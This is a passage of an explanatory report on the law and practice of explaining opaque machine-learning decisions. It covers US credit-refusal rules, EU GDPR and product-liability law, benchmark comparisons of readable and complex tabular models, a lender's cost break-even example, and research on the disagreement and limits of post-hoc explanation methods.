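The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rejected complexity as a defence for lenders in Circular 2022-03, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). It concluded that lenders must give applicants specific and accurate reasons for a refusal, even if their algorithms make those reasons difficult or impossible to identify, and may not use an algorithm that prevents them from doing so. The Bureau wrote that a lender's failure to understand its own methods is "not a cognizable defense", meaning that a court should not accept it.

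Under the circular's first footnote, a lender that uses post-hoc explanations must be able to validate their accuracy, because they only approximate the model. The agency warned that this may be impossible for less interpretable models, and it set no method or threshold for validation. The choice of test matters, because the simple imitation in the loan example, which gets every refusal wrong, could do well when tested on all applicants but would fail completely when tested on only the refused ones.

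Another footnote affects lenders that buy credit scores. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a separate law, requires them to tell the applicant up to four key factors that lowered the score, or five if one is the number of recent credit enquiries. Passing on that list does not satisfy the duty to give reasons for the refusal, so a lender still has to work out what its own decision depended on.

The agency withdrew the circular in May 2025 along with 66 other guidance documents, which PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* (2025) lists. Acting director Russell Vought wrote that the agency should not enforce or rely on them during its review. The withdrawal is "not necessarily final", according to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025).

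The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B impose the duty to give reasons, and the withdrawal changed neither. Refused applicants can sue under the Act, and agencies other than the CFPB also enforce it. Applicants have lost a plain statement from a federal agency that they could cite in court, and probably some of that agency's willingness to act for them.

The American Bankers Association welcomed the withdrawals. Its president, Rob Nichols, complained that the CFPB had often presented new rules as guidance. This is a weak objection to the circular's main conclusion, which follows closely from Regulation B, but a better one to the footnote, because Regulation B does not mention validating approximations. In practice, a lender still has to validate its explanation method, because otherwise it cannot know whether its letters are accurate.

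### Complexity in EU data protection law

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had found her not creditworthy. She complained to the data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The company had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score suggesting her credit was very good.

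An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to more information. Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had given her nothing more. She challenged that decision, and a Vienna court asked the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union, what the company had to tell her. The Court of Justice answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22).

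The case depended on two articles of the GDPR. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Article 15(1)(h) entitles a person facing this kind of automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

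The court held that this is a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Complex operations do not relieve an organisation of its duty to explain (paragraph 61 of the judgment). The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so a company cannot simply send a complex formula or a detailed description of every step (paragraph 59).

Paragraph 62 suggests an easier way to comply. The Vienna court could find it enough to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the refused loan applicant that ordinary debt would have brought her under the limit. The judgment therefore rejected the complexity plea without requiring companies to use readable models.

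A single sentence like that may not be enough. Under paragraph 61, the applicant must also be able to understand which of her data the lender used, and a sentence about debt does not show whether the model also considered her postcode. Listing the data along with one or two counterfactuals would be safer. Teams with readable models also have to write an explanation. A lender that sent the applicant its additive model's equation in log odds would probably fail the test in paragraph 59, even though the equation describes the model exactly.

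"Actually applied" means, in effect, that an explanation must be faithful to the method used. The equal weighting that Dun & Bradstreet described had produced a good score, but the profile behind the refusal was bad. If the Vienna court confirms that the two results differed, the company will have to explain why, and a plausible account of how such scores usually work would not be enough.

The phone operator refused the contract, but the customer's claim was against the company that scored her. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court had held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the business that receives the score relies heavily on it. A vendor that sells scores may therefore owe explanations directly to people who have never been its customers.

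The Court of Justice of the European Union only interprets EU law, and the national court must decide the dispute itself, as the Court explains in its press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that it didn't have to tell the customer any more because the information was a trade secret. EU law defines a trade secret as information that is not generally known, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A scoring formula could easily qualify.

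The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company claiming secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court of Justice did not order the company in this case to publish its formula. It also held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. Weighing the interests should not result in the person being told nothing.

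The Vienna court's expert had proposed giving the customer much more: the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, the ranges of data that earn the same value, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the company's account. Most of this would be more useful to a judge than to her. Most customers could not follow the formula, and the other scores are personal data about other people. But an authority with all of it could test whether the company's plain-language account was true.

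An engineering team should therefore prepare both a short explanation for the person and a technical file that it can hand to an authority. If the team buys its model, it needs a contract that obliges the vendor to supply that file.

US courts have treated secret scores differently from case to case. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence because the Wisconsin judge had seen his high-risk score from COMPAS, the proprietary tool that Rudin criticises. He argued that the vendor's secrecy prevented him from checking the score's accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal, reasoning that he could see the scores and check the answers behind them, many of which came from public records or from him, and that the judge had other reasons for the sentence.

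The court did bar judges from using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and it required that they receive a written warning that the vendor does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Still, being able to check the answers is only a partial remedy, because Loomis could have found a wrong conviction date but could not have learned whether a correct date counted for too much.

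In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged their school district's use of scores that estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores, but the software company SAS kept the calculation secret. A federal judge in Texas let the teachers' claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check their scores, which could be wrong because of anything from a typing mistake to a fault in the code. He wrote that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with fair procedure, the proper remedy would seem to be to overturn the policy and let the company keep its secrets. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify.

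The two rulings can be reconciled because their facts differ. Loomis could check the inputs, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence, whereas the teachers could not reproduce their scores and could lose their jobs over a low one. The Texas ruling is also weaker authority, since it came from a trial court before any trial and does not bind other courts. Both cases rested on the constitutional right to due process, which applies against the government but not against private companies. Regulation B requires private lenders in the US to give rejected applicants reasons, but lenders can name the factors without revealing how they weigh them, so they have little need to claim secrecy.

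### Proving a defect under the new EU directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, governs compensation for people harmed by defective products. It treats software, including AI systems and software used over the internet, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. The original text covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old directive covers those placed on the market before that date, so neither would have applied to a product launched on 9 December. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) closed the gap by changing the wording to "after 8 December".

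Suppose an insulin pump uses a neural network to set doses, and a patient is hospitalized after an overdose. Under the directive, she has to prove that the pump was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Her case could still be very difficult to prove if the evidence is inside a neural network and the manufacturer has all the records.

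The directive first gives her a way to get the evidence. If she presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, such as hospital tests and the pump's dose history, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has. The order can cover documents the manufacturer has to compile from its existing records. The court may also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, if the cost and effort are proportionate. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary, and it can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees the documents or attends the hearings. As in the Austrian case, a secrecy claim affects how and how much the manufacturer discloses, but does not automatically block disclosure.

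The directive then lets the patient prove some things indirectly:

| What the patient shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer failed to disclose evidence that it had to disclose | The pump was defective |
| The pump broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The pump was defective |
| An obvious malfunction in normal use caused the harm | The pump was defective |
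| The pump was defective, and such a defect typically causes this kind of harm | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | Whichever of these was too difficult to prove |

Missing logs can trigger the presumption about safety rules. Recital 46, in the directive's explanatory preamble, gives the example of a product that lacks a legally required ability to log information about its operation. For now, this may help fewer people than it seems to, because the AI Act's logging rules for AI in products such as medical devices will not apply until August 2028. A patient with a pump sold in 2027 would have to find a logging duty in some other law. The patient could not get missing logs through disclosure either, because a manufacturer only has to disclose evidence that it has.

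The last row of the table matters most for opaque models. Recital 48 lists machine learning among the things that can make a case complex, and mentions claims in which someone would otherwise have to explain "the inner workings of an AI system". The patient must argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove it or explain which features of the network make it so. She then only needs to show that a defect is likely, whereas national courts often demand a high degree of probability. If the experts put the chance of a defect at 60%, she might lose under the usual standard and win under this one, assuming the judge takes "likely", which the directive does not define, to mean more likely than not.

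The manufacturer can dispute that proof is excessively difficult, and can rebut any of the presumptions. It could run the same version of the software on the recorded glucose readings and show that the dose was right, or present test results from thousands of similar patients. A manufacturer with good records and tests may therefore do well even if its model is opaque. But a manufacturer that tells the court its network is impossible to understand helps the patient show that proof is excessively difficult.

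### Faults that nobody could have discovered

Under the development-risk defence, a manufacturer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. Recital 52 sets the standard at the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, whatever the manufacturer knew, so a company cannot rely on its own engineers' failure to understand the model.

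The manufacturer might argue instead that nobody understands neural networks of that size. However, the defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, which here means that the pump was unsafe. A test could reveal that the pump gives overdoses even if no expert can say why. The manufacturer would have to prove that no test known at the time could have revealed the problem. That is conceivable for a failure caused by an extremely rare combination of inputs, but hard to prove for software that the manufacturer can run millions of times in simulation.

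Under Recital 32, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable when that behaviour causes harm. The recital does not mention the development-risk defence, so courts will have to decide how the two interact.

The relevant period may also be long, because the defence depends on what was known when the product went on the market or while it was under the manufacturer's control, and control lasts as long as the manufacturer can send updates. If researchers published a test in 2029 that exposed the pump's fault, a manufacturer still updating the pump would probably struggle to use the defence for later injuries. The manufacturer also cannot escape liability by showing that the defect appeared only after the sale if software under its control caused it.

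The defence varies by country because the directive lets member states restrict it. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey of national laws, reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany will keep it for everything except genetically engineered products. The same undiscoverable fault in a pump could therefore lead to compensation in Finland but not in Germany.

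### Countries without a national law

Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. With less than four months to go, Reed Smith counted three that had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve with draft laws, seven that had taken only early steps, and five with no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports that Austria had consulted on a draft but still had no government bill in parliament five days before the deadline.

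The delay matters because a person generally cannot enforce a directive directly against a private company. If the patient lived in a country without a new law, she would have to sue under the old one. Judges there should interpret the old law in line with the directive where the law's wording allows, but they may not be able to read a set of new presumptions into it.

The directive is supposed to create uniform rules, but national laws may still differ once they are finished. Reed Smith found that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", which could make the presumption easier to get. The firm expects that courts may have to decide whether the directive allows this.

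The old rules still apply to products, including software, from before 9 December, but the directive treats a substantially modified product as new, even if the modification comes from an update or an AI system's continued learning. Unless product-safety law sets its own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, and changes or increases the danger. A decision by the pump's maker to replace a simple dosing formula with a neural network in 2027 would probably qualify.

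### Where opacity still helps a defendant

The refused loan applicant could not claim under the Product Liability Directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of personal data files. Recital 24 excludes purely financial loss, invasions of privacy and discrimination, the harms that credit, hiring and insurance models are most likely to cause.

The GDPR would help her if the decision was fully automated. If a loan officer considered her score and then used their own judgment to decide, she might not have the right to an explanation that the Austrian customer won. Article 86 of the AI Act should cover some of these cases from December 2027, but it gives a right to an explanation, not to compensation.

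Suppose the lender's 30% estimate came from a handful of unlucky borrowers, and the refusal forced her to take a loan elsewhere that cost £2,000 more. Every entry in her file was correct, so she cannot point to an error there. If national law allowed a claim, she would probably have to prove that the lender was careless in relying on so little data, and that a careful lender would have approved her. The evidence would be in a validation report she has never seen. Some European countries have traditionally given claimants little access to the other side's documents, and the directive's new disclosure rules apply only to claims about defective products. In those countries, she could lose because she could not show what was wrong with the model, even if the lender never defended it.

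The European Commission proposed a second directive for claims like this in 2022. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament argued in October 2026 about whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens want liability rules for AI companies, while Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI, and it would not help the applicant recover her £2,000.

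US federal law generally doesn't require private companies to explain their decisions, except in areas such as credit. A job applicant rejected by an employer's model can demand documents once a lawsuit is under way, but she must first give the court enough facts to make her claim plausible. That is difficult if she has only a two-line rejection email and doesn't know that a model ranked her.

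## How much accuracy readable models give up, and what it is worth

A lender has to give reasons to the applicants it refuses, whichever model it uses. A readable model makes those reasons easier to produce, but the lender loses money if that model approves more people who go on to default. Good readable models have predicted almost as well as complex ones in researchers' comparisons on consumer-credit data, though they do much worse on some other kinds of data.

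### Results on tables

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 kinds of model on 51 real datasets chosen by hand from 1,053. One of the models was the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a readable model that adds up a curve for each input and terms for some pairs of inputs.

The two main measures were Elo and improvability. Elo, which comes from chess, is based on how often one model beats another, so a model with a 400-point lead should win about 10 times out of 11. Improvability measures the gap between a model's error and the best model's error on the same data. If those errors are 10 and 9, the model's improvability is 10%.

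| Model | Elo, standard settings | Elo, tuned and combined | Improvability, tuned and combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP (neural network) | 1,246 | 1,569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,206 | 1,532 | 8.3% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,432 | 1,489 | 7.6% |
| EBM | 1,202 | 1,292 | 14.4% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

"Tuned and combined" means the researchers tried about 200 settings for each model and blended the predictions of several versions. On these figures, LightGBM should beat the EBM on about four in five datasets, and the EBM should beat linear models on about nine in ten.

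The credit results look quite different from these averages. The next table shows AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who repaid. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

| Data | Logistic regression | EBM | LightGBM | Best model tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (10,459 records) | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
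| Credit cards (30,000) | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| "Give Me Some Credit" competition (150,000) | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 0.867 |
| German credit (1,000) | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 | 0.796 |
| Polish company bankruptcies (5,910) | 0.891 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.981 |

In the first four rows, the EBM's improvability works out to between about 1% and 4%, far below its average of 14.4%. The largest gap, on the German data, may mean little because scores there varied by about 0.02 between tests. These rows support Rudin's claim that readable models lose little on tables with meaningful columns. Logistic regression did noticeably worse, so a lender should not judge readable models by the oldest one. However, on the bankruptcy data, the EBM beat the boosted trees but lost clearly to TabPFNv2, a newer kind of neural network.

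Some of the EBM's largest accuracy gaps were on yes-or-no questions outside lending. In detecting contaminants in hazelnut spread, its AUC was 0.976 and the best model's was 0.992, so its shortfall from a perfect score of 1 was about three times as large. In predicting whether airline customers were satisfied, its shortfall was nearly three times LightGBM's. The EBM was also less accurate at predicting some quantities. Its error was 25% higher than LightGBM's and 45% higher than the best model's for a property of proteins, and 33% and 80% higher, respectively, for the noise wing sections make in an air flow. A likely reason is that an EBM with terms for pairs of inputs cannot represent an effect that depends on three inputs at once, and physical processes often have such effects. But its error was also 23% higher than LightGBM's for house prices in Miami, while for people's healthcare insurance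 expenses it came within 0.2% of the best result.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, performed best at predicting quantities. No method was consistently best for yes-or-no outcomes such as default. A dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best, so a lender that wants a readable model has to test several.

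### Foundation models for tables

TabPFNv2 is a tabular foundation model, a neural network trained in advance on a very large number of tables. A lender gives such a model its past loans and a new application, and gets a prediction without training anything. The lender never has a formula of its own to read, and each prediction can depend on any of the past loans.

These models have improved quickly. *TabPFN-3* (Grinsztajn, Flöge and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version that learned only from synthetic data. In a single pass, it beats every other model on TabArena, including the tuned and combined ones. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning* reproduces the official leaderboard from June 2026. On the 36 smaller datasets, TabPFN-3 was 253 Elo points ahead of LightGBM, which again means winning about four times in five.

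*Beyond IID* (2026), co-written by developers of TabPFN, found limits to this lead. Across 142 datasets, foundation models matched or beat tuned conventional models up to about 100,000 rows. They fell behind on larger datasets and when predicting for groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. A bank with a million past loans may therefore gain little from a foundation model. The comparison did not include EBMs, so it can't show how much accuracy a readable model would lose under these conditions.

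The results favour complex models most clearly for teams with small or medium-sized tables. Foundation models also make Rudin's proposed comparison easier, because a team can run one on its data in an afternoon and see how much less accurate its scorecard is.

### What FinRegLab found about lending

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit that tests financial technology, studied credit models with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford's business school. FinRegLab's *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023) evaluates the tools lenders use to diagnose machine-learning models. Seven of the tools came from technology companies, including Fiddler, H2O.ai and Zest AI, and several were open-source. The study is therefore more relevant to the second position, explaining a complex model afterwards, than to how much accuracy a readable model gives up.

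A shorter paper from the same project, also called *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, treats transparency mainly as a means to other goals, such as responsible risk-taking and preventing discrimination. It reports that automated tools can improve measures of fairness by searching many alternative models for less discriminatory ones. This supports testing a lending model's results directly, as advocates of the third position recommend. A lender could search readable models in the same way, since there are often many models with similar accuracy.

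FinRegLab (2025) compared models and data sources for consumer lending and found that machine learning, combined with cash-flow data from applicants' accounts, could significantly improve predictions and widen access to credit without raising lenders' default risk. This is good evidence against keeping an old scorecard but weaker evidence against readable models, because readable models such as EBMs are also machine learning and can use the same cash-flow data. If a lender gives the new data only to its complex model, it will credit the model with gains that came from the data.

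### Results on images

For images, the readable option is a concept bottleneck model. Koh and colleagues found slight differences in accuracy, one in favour of the readable model and one against it, which suggests that little accuracy is lost when experts know which features matter and are willing to label them on the training images. But leakage can raise such a model's test score above what the concepts alone could achieve, so engineers should check for it before treating a small gap as evidence for a readable model.

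### Why the studies disagree

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 datasets, in 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability on tabular data. This is consistent with the TabArena averages, where the EBM is behind, because a strict trade-off would mean that readability always reduces accuracy, and the TabArena credit results also show that it doesn't.

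Tuning accounts for some of the disagreement. At default settings, the EBM and LightGBM are 4 Elo points apart in TabArena. Tuning and ensembling widen the gap to 240, because LightGBM gains much more from them. A study that skipped these steps could reasonably report that the two models perform equally well. The choice of comparison model also matters, because CatBoost is well ahead of the EBM even at default settings.

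The choice of data can reverse a ranking. Kalelioğlu (2026), in *Tabular Models Benchmark*, tested 13 models on 19 datasets, and logistic regression finished slightly ahead of XGBoost, a boosted-tree program. In TabArena, by contrast, XGBoost leads linear models by hundreds of points, with or without tuning.

Most benchmarks also leave out work that a real team would do. Erickson and colleagues did no feature engineering (adding useful new columns to the data), and they acknowledge that it could change the ranking. A credit analyst, for example, would probably add the debt-to-income ratio. This helps an EBM in particular, which can then fit one curve for the ratio instead of using up a pairwise term on debt and income.

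How researchers divide the data also matters. TabArena tests models on randomly chosen rows, and *Beyond IID* uses fraud detection to show why this suits some tasks and not others. An analyst looking for fraud among past transactions can test on a random sample. An analyst trying to stop new fraud should train on older transactions and test on later ones, because a random split would make models that exploit patterns specific to a period look better than they are. A lender also needs to predict future cases, so it should hold back its most recent loans for the test.

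Elo adds to the confusion because it doesn't account for the size of a win. LightGBM's lead of 0.001 on the credit-card data counts as much as its large lead on proteins.

A model that a benchmark labels readable may not be. In TabArena, each EBM result blends models trained on eight overlapping portions of the data, and some datasets have more than 1,000 columns. A lender that needs a model with 11 curves should test that model, since the published score shows only what the method can achieve with no size limit. Billa and colleagues use proxies for readability, such as the size of a decision tree, and say that no consistent, objective scale exists across different types of model.

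### The price of the gap for one lender

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an older finding that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. It recommends starting with a simple model and measuring the gain from each increase in complexity. Whether the last few per cent are worth having depends on how much money is at stake in each prediction.

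The amounts in this example are invented. A lender makes 60,000 loans a year of $5,000 each and loses 60% of the loan, or $3,000, when a borrower defaults. If its readable model raises the default rate by 0.1 percentage points, 60 more borrowers default and the lender loses $180,000 a year. If the rate rises by 0.5 points, 300 more default and the loss is $900,000.

The complex model has extra costs of its own:

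| Extra yearly cost of the complex model | Amount |
|---|---|
| Producing and validating explanations | $250,000 |
| Slower approval by validators and supervisors | $60,000 |
| 400 more disputed refusals, at $125 each | $50,000 |
| Total | $360,000 |

A black-box model could realistically take longer to get approved. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite an industry survey in which explainability was the issue that financial firms raised most often when discussing AI with their supervisors.

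The break-even gap is the rise in the default rate at which both models cost the same:

break-even gap = C / (N × A × L)

Suppose a lender makes 60,000 loans of $5,000 a year, loses 60% of the amount when a loan defaults, and would pay $360,000 a year more for the complex model than for the readable one. The two models cost the lender the same if the readable model's default rate is $360,000 / (60,000 × $5,000 × 0.6) = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points, higher. If it is only 0.1 points higher, the readable model saves the lender $180,000 a year, while at 0.5 points the complex model saves $540,000.

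Benchmarks report AUC, so the lender has to convert it into a default rate. Suppose 100,000 people apply, 10% of them would default, and the lender approves the 60,000 with the lowest scores. Suppose also that the scores of defaulters and of people who repay follow bell curves of equal width. The AUCs from the credit-card data then give these results:

| Model | AUC | Default rate among approved borrowers | Yearly losses compared with the EBM |
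|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.745 | 4.65% | $1.6 million more |
| EBM | 0.784 | 3.78% | |
| LightGBM | 0.785 | 3.76% | $40,000 less |
| Best model tested | 0.788 | 3.69% | $160,000 less |

Neither complex model saves enough to cover the $360,000. The lender gains far more by replacing logistic regression with an EBM than by replacing the EBM with anything else.

The answer changes for a bigger lender. With 600,000 loans a year, the best model would save about $1.6 million. Dispute costs would grow tenfold to $500,000, but the cost of explanations and approval might stay about the same, bringing the total to $810,000. The break-even gap would fall to 0.045 points, so that lender should choose the complex model even though neither model's accuracy has changed.

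The formula assumes that the lender makes the same number of loans with either model. With a better model, the lender might also approve good borrowers it now refuses. If each repaid loan earns $400, 450 more of them would earn $180,000, as much as the lender would save by cutting the default rate by 0.1 percentage points.

A gap this small is hard to measure. If the lender randomly assigned half of its 60,000 loans to each model, it would know the difference in default rates only to within about 0.3 points either way, a margin larger than the break-even gap. Scoring the same past applicants with both models and studying the cases where the models disagree would work better, although the lender won't know whether the people it refused would have repaid. When the estimate is this close to break-even, the lender can reasonably decide on other grounds, such as how easily applicants can contest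 a mistake.

The third position, judging a model by its results, changes the trade-off only where a team can leave out explanations altogether. A US lender cannot, because Regulation B requires it to give reasons for refusing credit. An engineer who predicts wing noise has no applicants to give reasons to, so explanations add almost no work. The accuracy gap is also large, and both facts favour the complex model.

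### Skills, upkeep and purchased models

The same formula should include the costs of readable models. Few people know how to build a good one, and Billa and colleagues found that methods that aim for small models take significantly longer to train. If specialist staff for the readable model cost the lender $90,000 more a year, C falls to $270,000 and the break-even gap falls to 0.15 points. A foundation model works without tuning, so it needs less expertise. For a small team, that could matter more than the model's accuracy.

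Readable models also tend to run faster. In TabArena, the tuned and combined EBM took about 0.2 seconds to score 1,000 cases, compared with 2.6 seconds for LightGBM and 10 seconds for RealMLP. The difference matters to a company that screens millions of card payments, or one whose explanation method reruns the model thousands of times per case, but not to a lender with 100,000 applications a year. Grinsztajn and colleagues report that calculating SHAP values has become up to 120 times faster with TabPFN-3, so the time needed for explanations may shrink.

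Upkeep is harder to predict. TabPFN-3 appeared in May 2026, and by October Kalelioğlu was testing version 3.5, which scored well above TabPFN-3. A lender that adopts every new version has to repeat its validation and check its reason codes each time. If it keeps the old version, it gives up part of the accuracy advantage that led it to accept an opaque model.

Buying a model also makes a firm dependent on the vendor. The developers of TabPFN-3 offer a stronger version through an online interface, and it beats all models outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 Elo points on TabArena. A lender that uses it sends its data to an outside system and can examine only the output. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that a model's transparency depends partly on whether a firm built it in-house, whether its source is open, and whether a third party owns it.

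In the example, the lender might pay $80,000 a year for independent tests of a vendor's model and $100,000 to keep its own scorecard ready in case the vendor raises the price or withdraws the version the lender validated. These costs would raise C from $360,000 to $540,000 and the break-even gap from 0.2 to 0.3 points. Buying a simple scorecard whose vendor kept the points secret would involve much the same costs, with no extra accuracy.

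## Whether explanations match the model and help reviewers

The lender in the last section's example would spend $250,000 a year producing and validating explanations of its complex model. That money is well spent only if the explanations accurately describe the model and help people make better decisions.

### One refusal with two opposite explanations

The refused applicant has high debt and a recent missed payment, and scores 30%. If the lender compares her with people who only just passed, SHAP attributes all 14 points of the difference to debt, because they also have a missed payment. The lender could instead compare her with approved borrowers who have high debt but no missed payment. They score 14%, and SHAP attributes all 16 points of the difference to the missed payment.

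Both calculations use the same model and applicant, and both are correct. They answer different questions, but a refusal letter normally doesn't include the question its explanation answers. If her letter cites only the missed payment, she may think she can only wait, even though paying down her debt would get her the loan.

Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, produced the same effect with an artificial dataset of two groups of people. When they explained one person's result by comparing her with everyone instead of with her own group, almost all of the credit moved from one input to the other.

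### Methods that disagree

A lender that settles on a comparison group still has to choose an explanation method. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial firms for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

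The researchers turned these complaints into measures a team can reuse. Suppose one method lists debt, payment history, time in job and income as the top four reasons for a refusal, and another lists debt, time in job, payment history and number of credit cards. Three of the four reasons appear in both lists, so "feature agreement" is 0.75. Only debt has the same position in both, so "rank agreement" is 0.25.

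They then compared six methods, including LIME and SHAP, on four datasets. For a model that sorted news articles by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. LIME and SHAP agreed much more on photographs divided into patches, with feature agreement of 0.95. On tables, the methods disagreed more for credit data with 20 inputs than for court data with seven, and they disagreed at least as much for a neural network as for logistic regression.

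Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. But the disagreement leaves users without a good way to choose. When Krishna and colleagues showed another 25 people conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no way to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a way for engineers to adjust, during training, how much explanation methods disagree about a model. This could make explanations more consistent, but two methods can agree and both be misleading, so a team would still have to check the explanations against the model.

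*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated, some instability is unavoidable in rankings of their importance. Suppose a lender's applicants with high debt nearly always have many credit cards. Two equally accurate models could then differ, with one relying slightly more on debt and the other on the number of cards. A ranking that is faithful to each model must put debt first for one and cards first for the other, so it can change when the lender retrains. A ranking that never changes must be wrong about one of the models. The lender can avoid both problems only by leaving the two inputs unranked.

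In the paper's idealised account of boosted trees, when two inputs have correlation ρ, one gets 1/(1 − ρ²) times as much credit as the other, which is about 5 times as much when ρ is 0.9. Readable models have the same problem. A team that does not group such inputs under one reason should report them as a tie.

### What an attribution can reveal about a change

An attribution does not show how far the applicant's score would fall if she paid off her debt. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that using an attribution to infer even whether the score would fall can be no better than guessing.

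A SHAP attribution does not show how changing an input would change the score. Suppose two models use an applicant's debt as their only input. Both score an applicant who owes £20,000 at 15%, and both have an average score of 10%, so SHAP attributes 5 points to her debt in each. If she owed £19,000, her score would fall to 14% in one model but rise to 16% in the other, which has an odd dip at £20,000. The attribution depends only on her score and the average, so she cannot use it to work out which model she faces.

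The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under these conditions:

- The attributions add up to the gap between the person's score and the average score. If the model simply adds separate effects, each input's attribution depends only on its own effect. SHAP meets both requirements, as does Integrated Gradients, a method for neural networks.
- The comparison group includes values some distance from the person's own.
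- The type of model is flexible enough to behave in any of the ways in question near the person's case, and to follow straight-line segments elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks are.

Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the model behaves in one way or another near this case, such as rising or falling with debt. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly ruling it out when it is absent. Under the theorem, in the worst case,

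specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin toss achieves 50% on both, and no rule based on the attribution can guarantee a better combination.

Real models may not be as bad as the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they changed the inputs slightly and checked whether the models' responses could have been predicted from the attributions. Predictions based on SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and other methods that use only inputs near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

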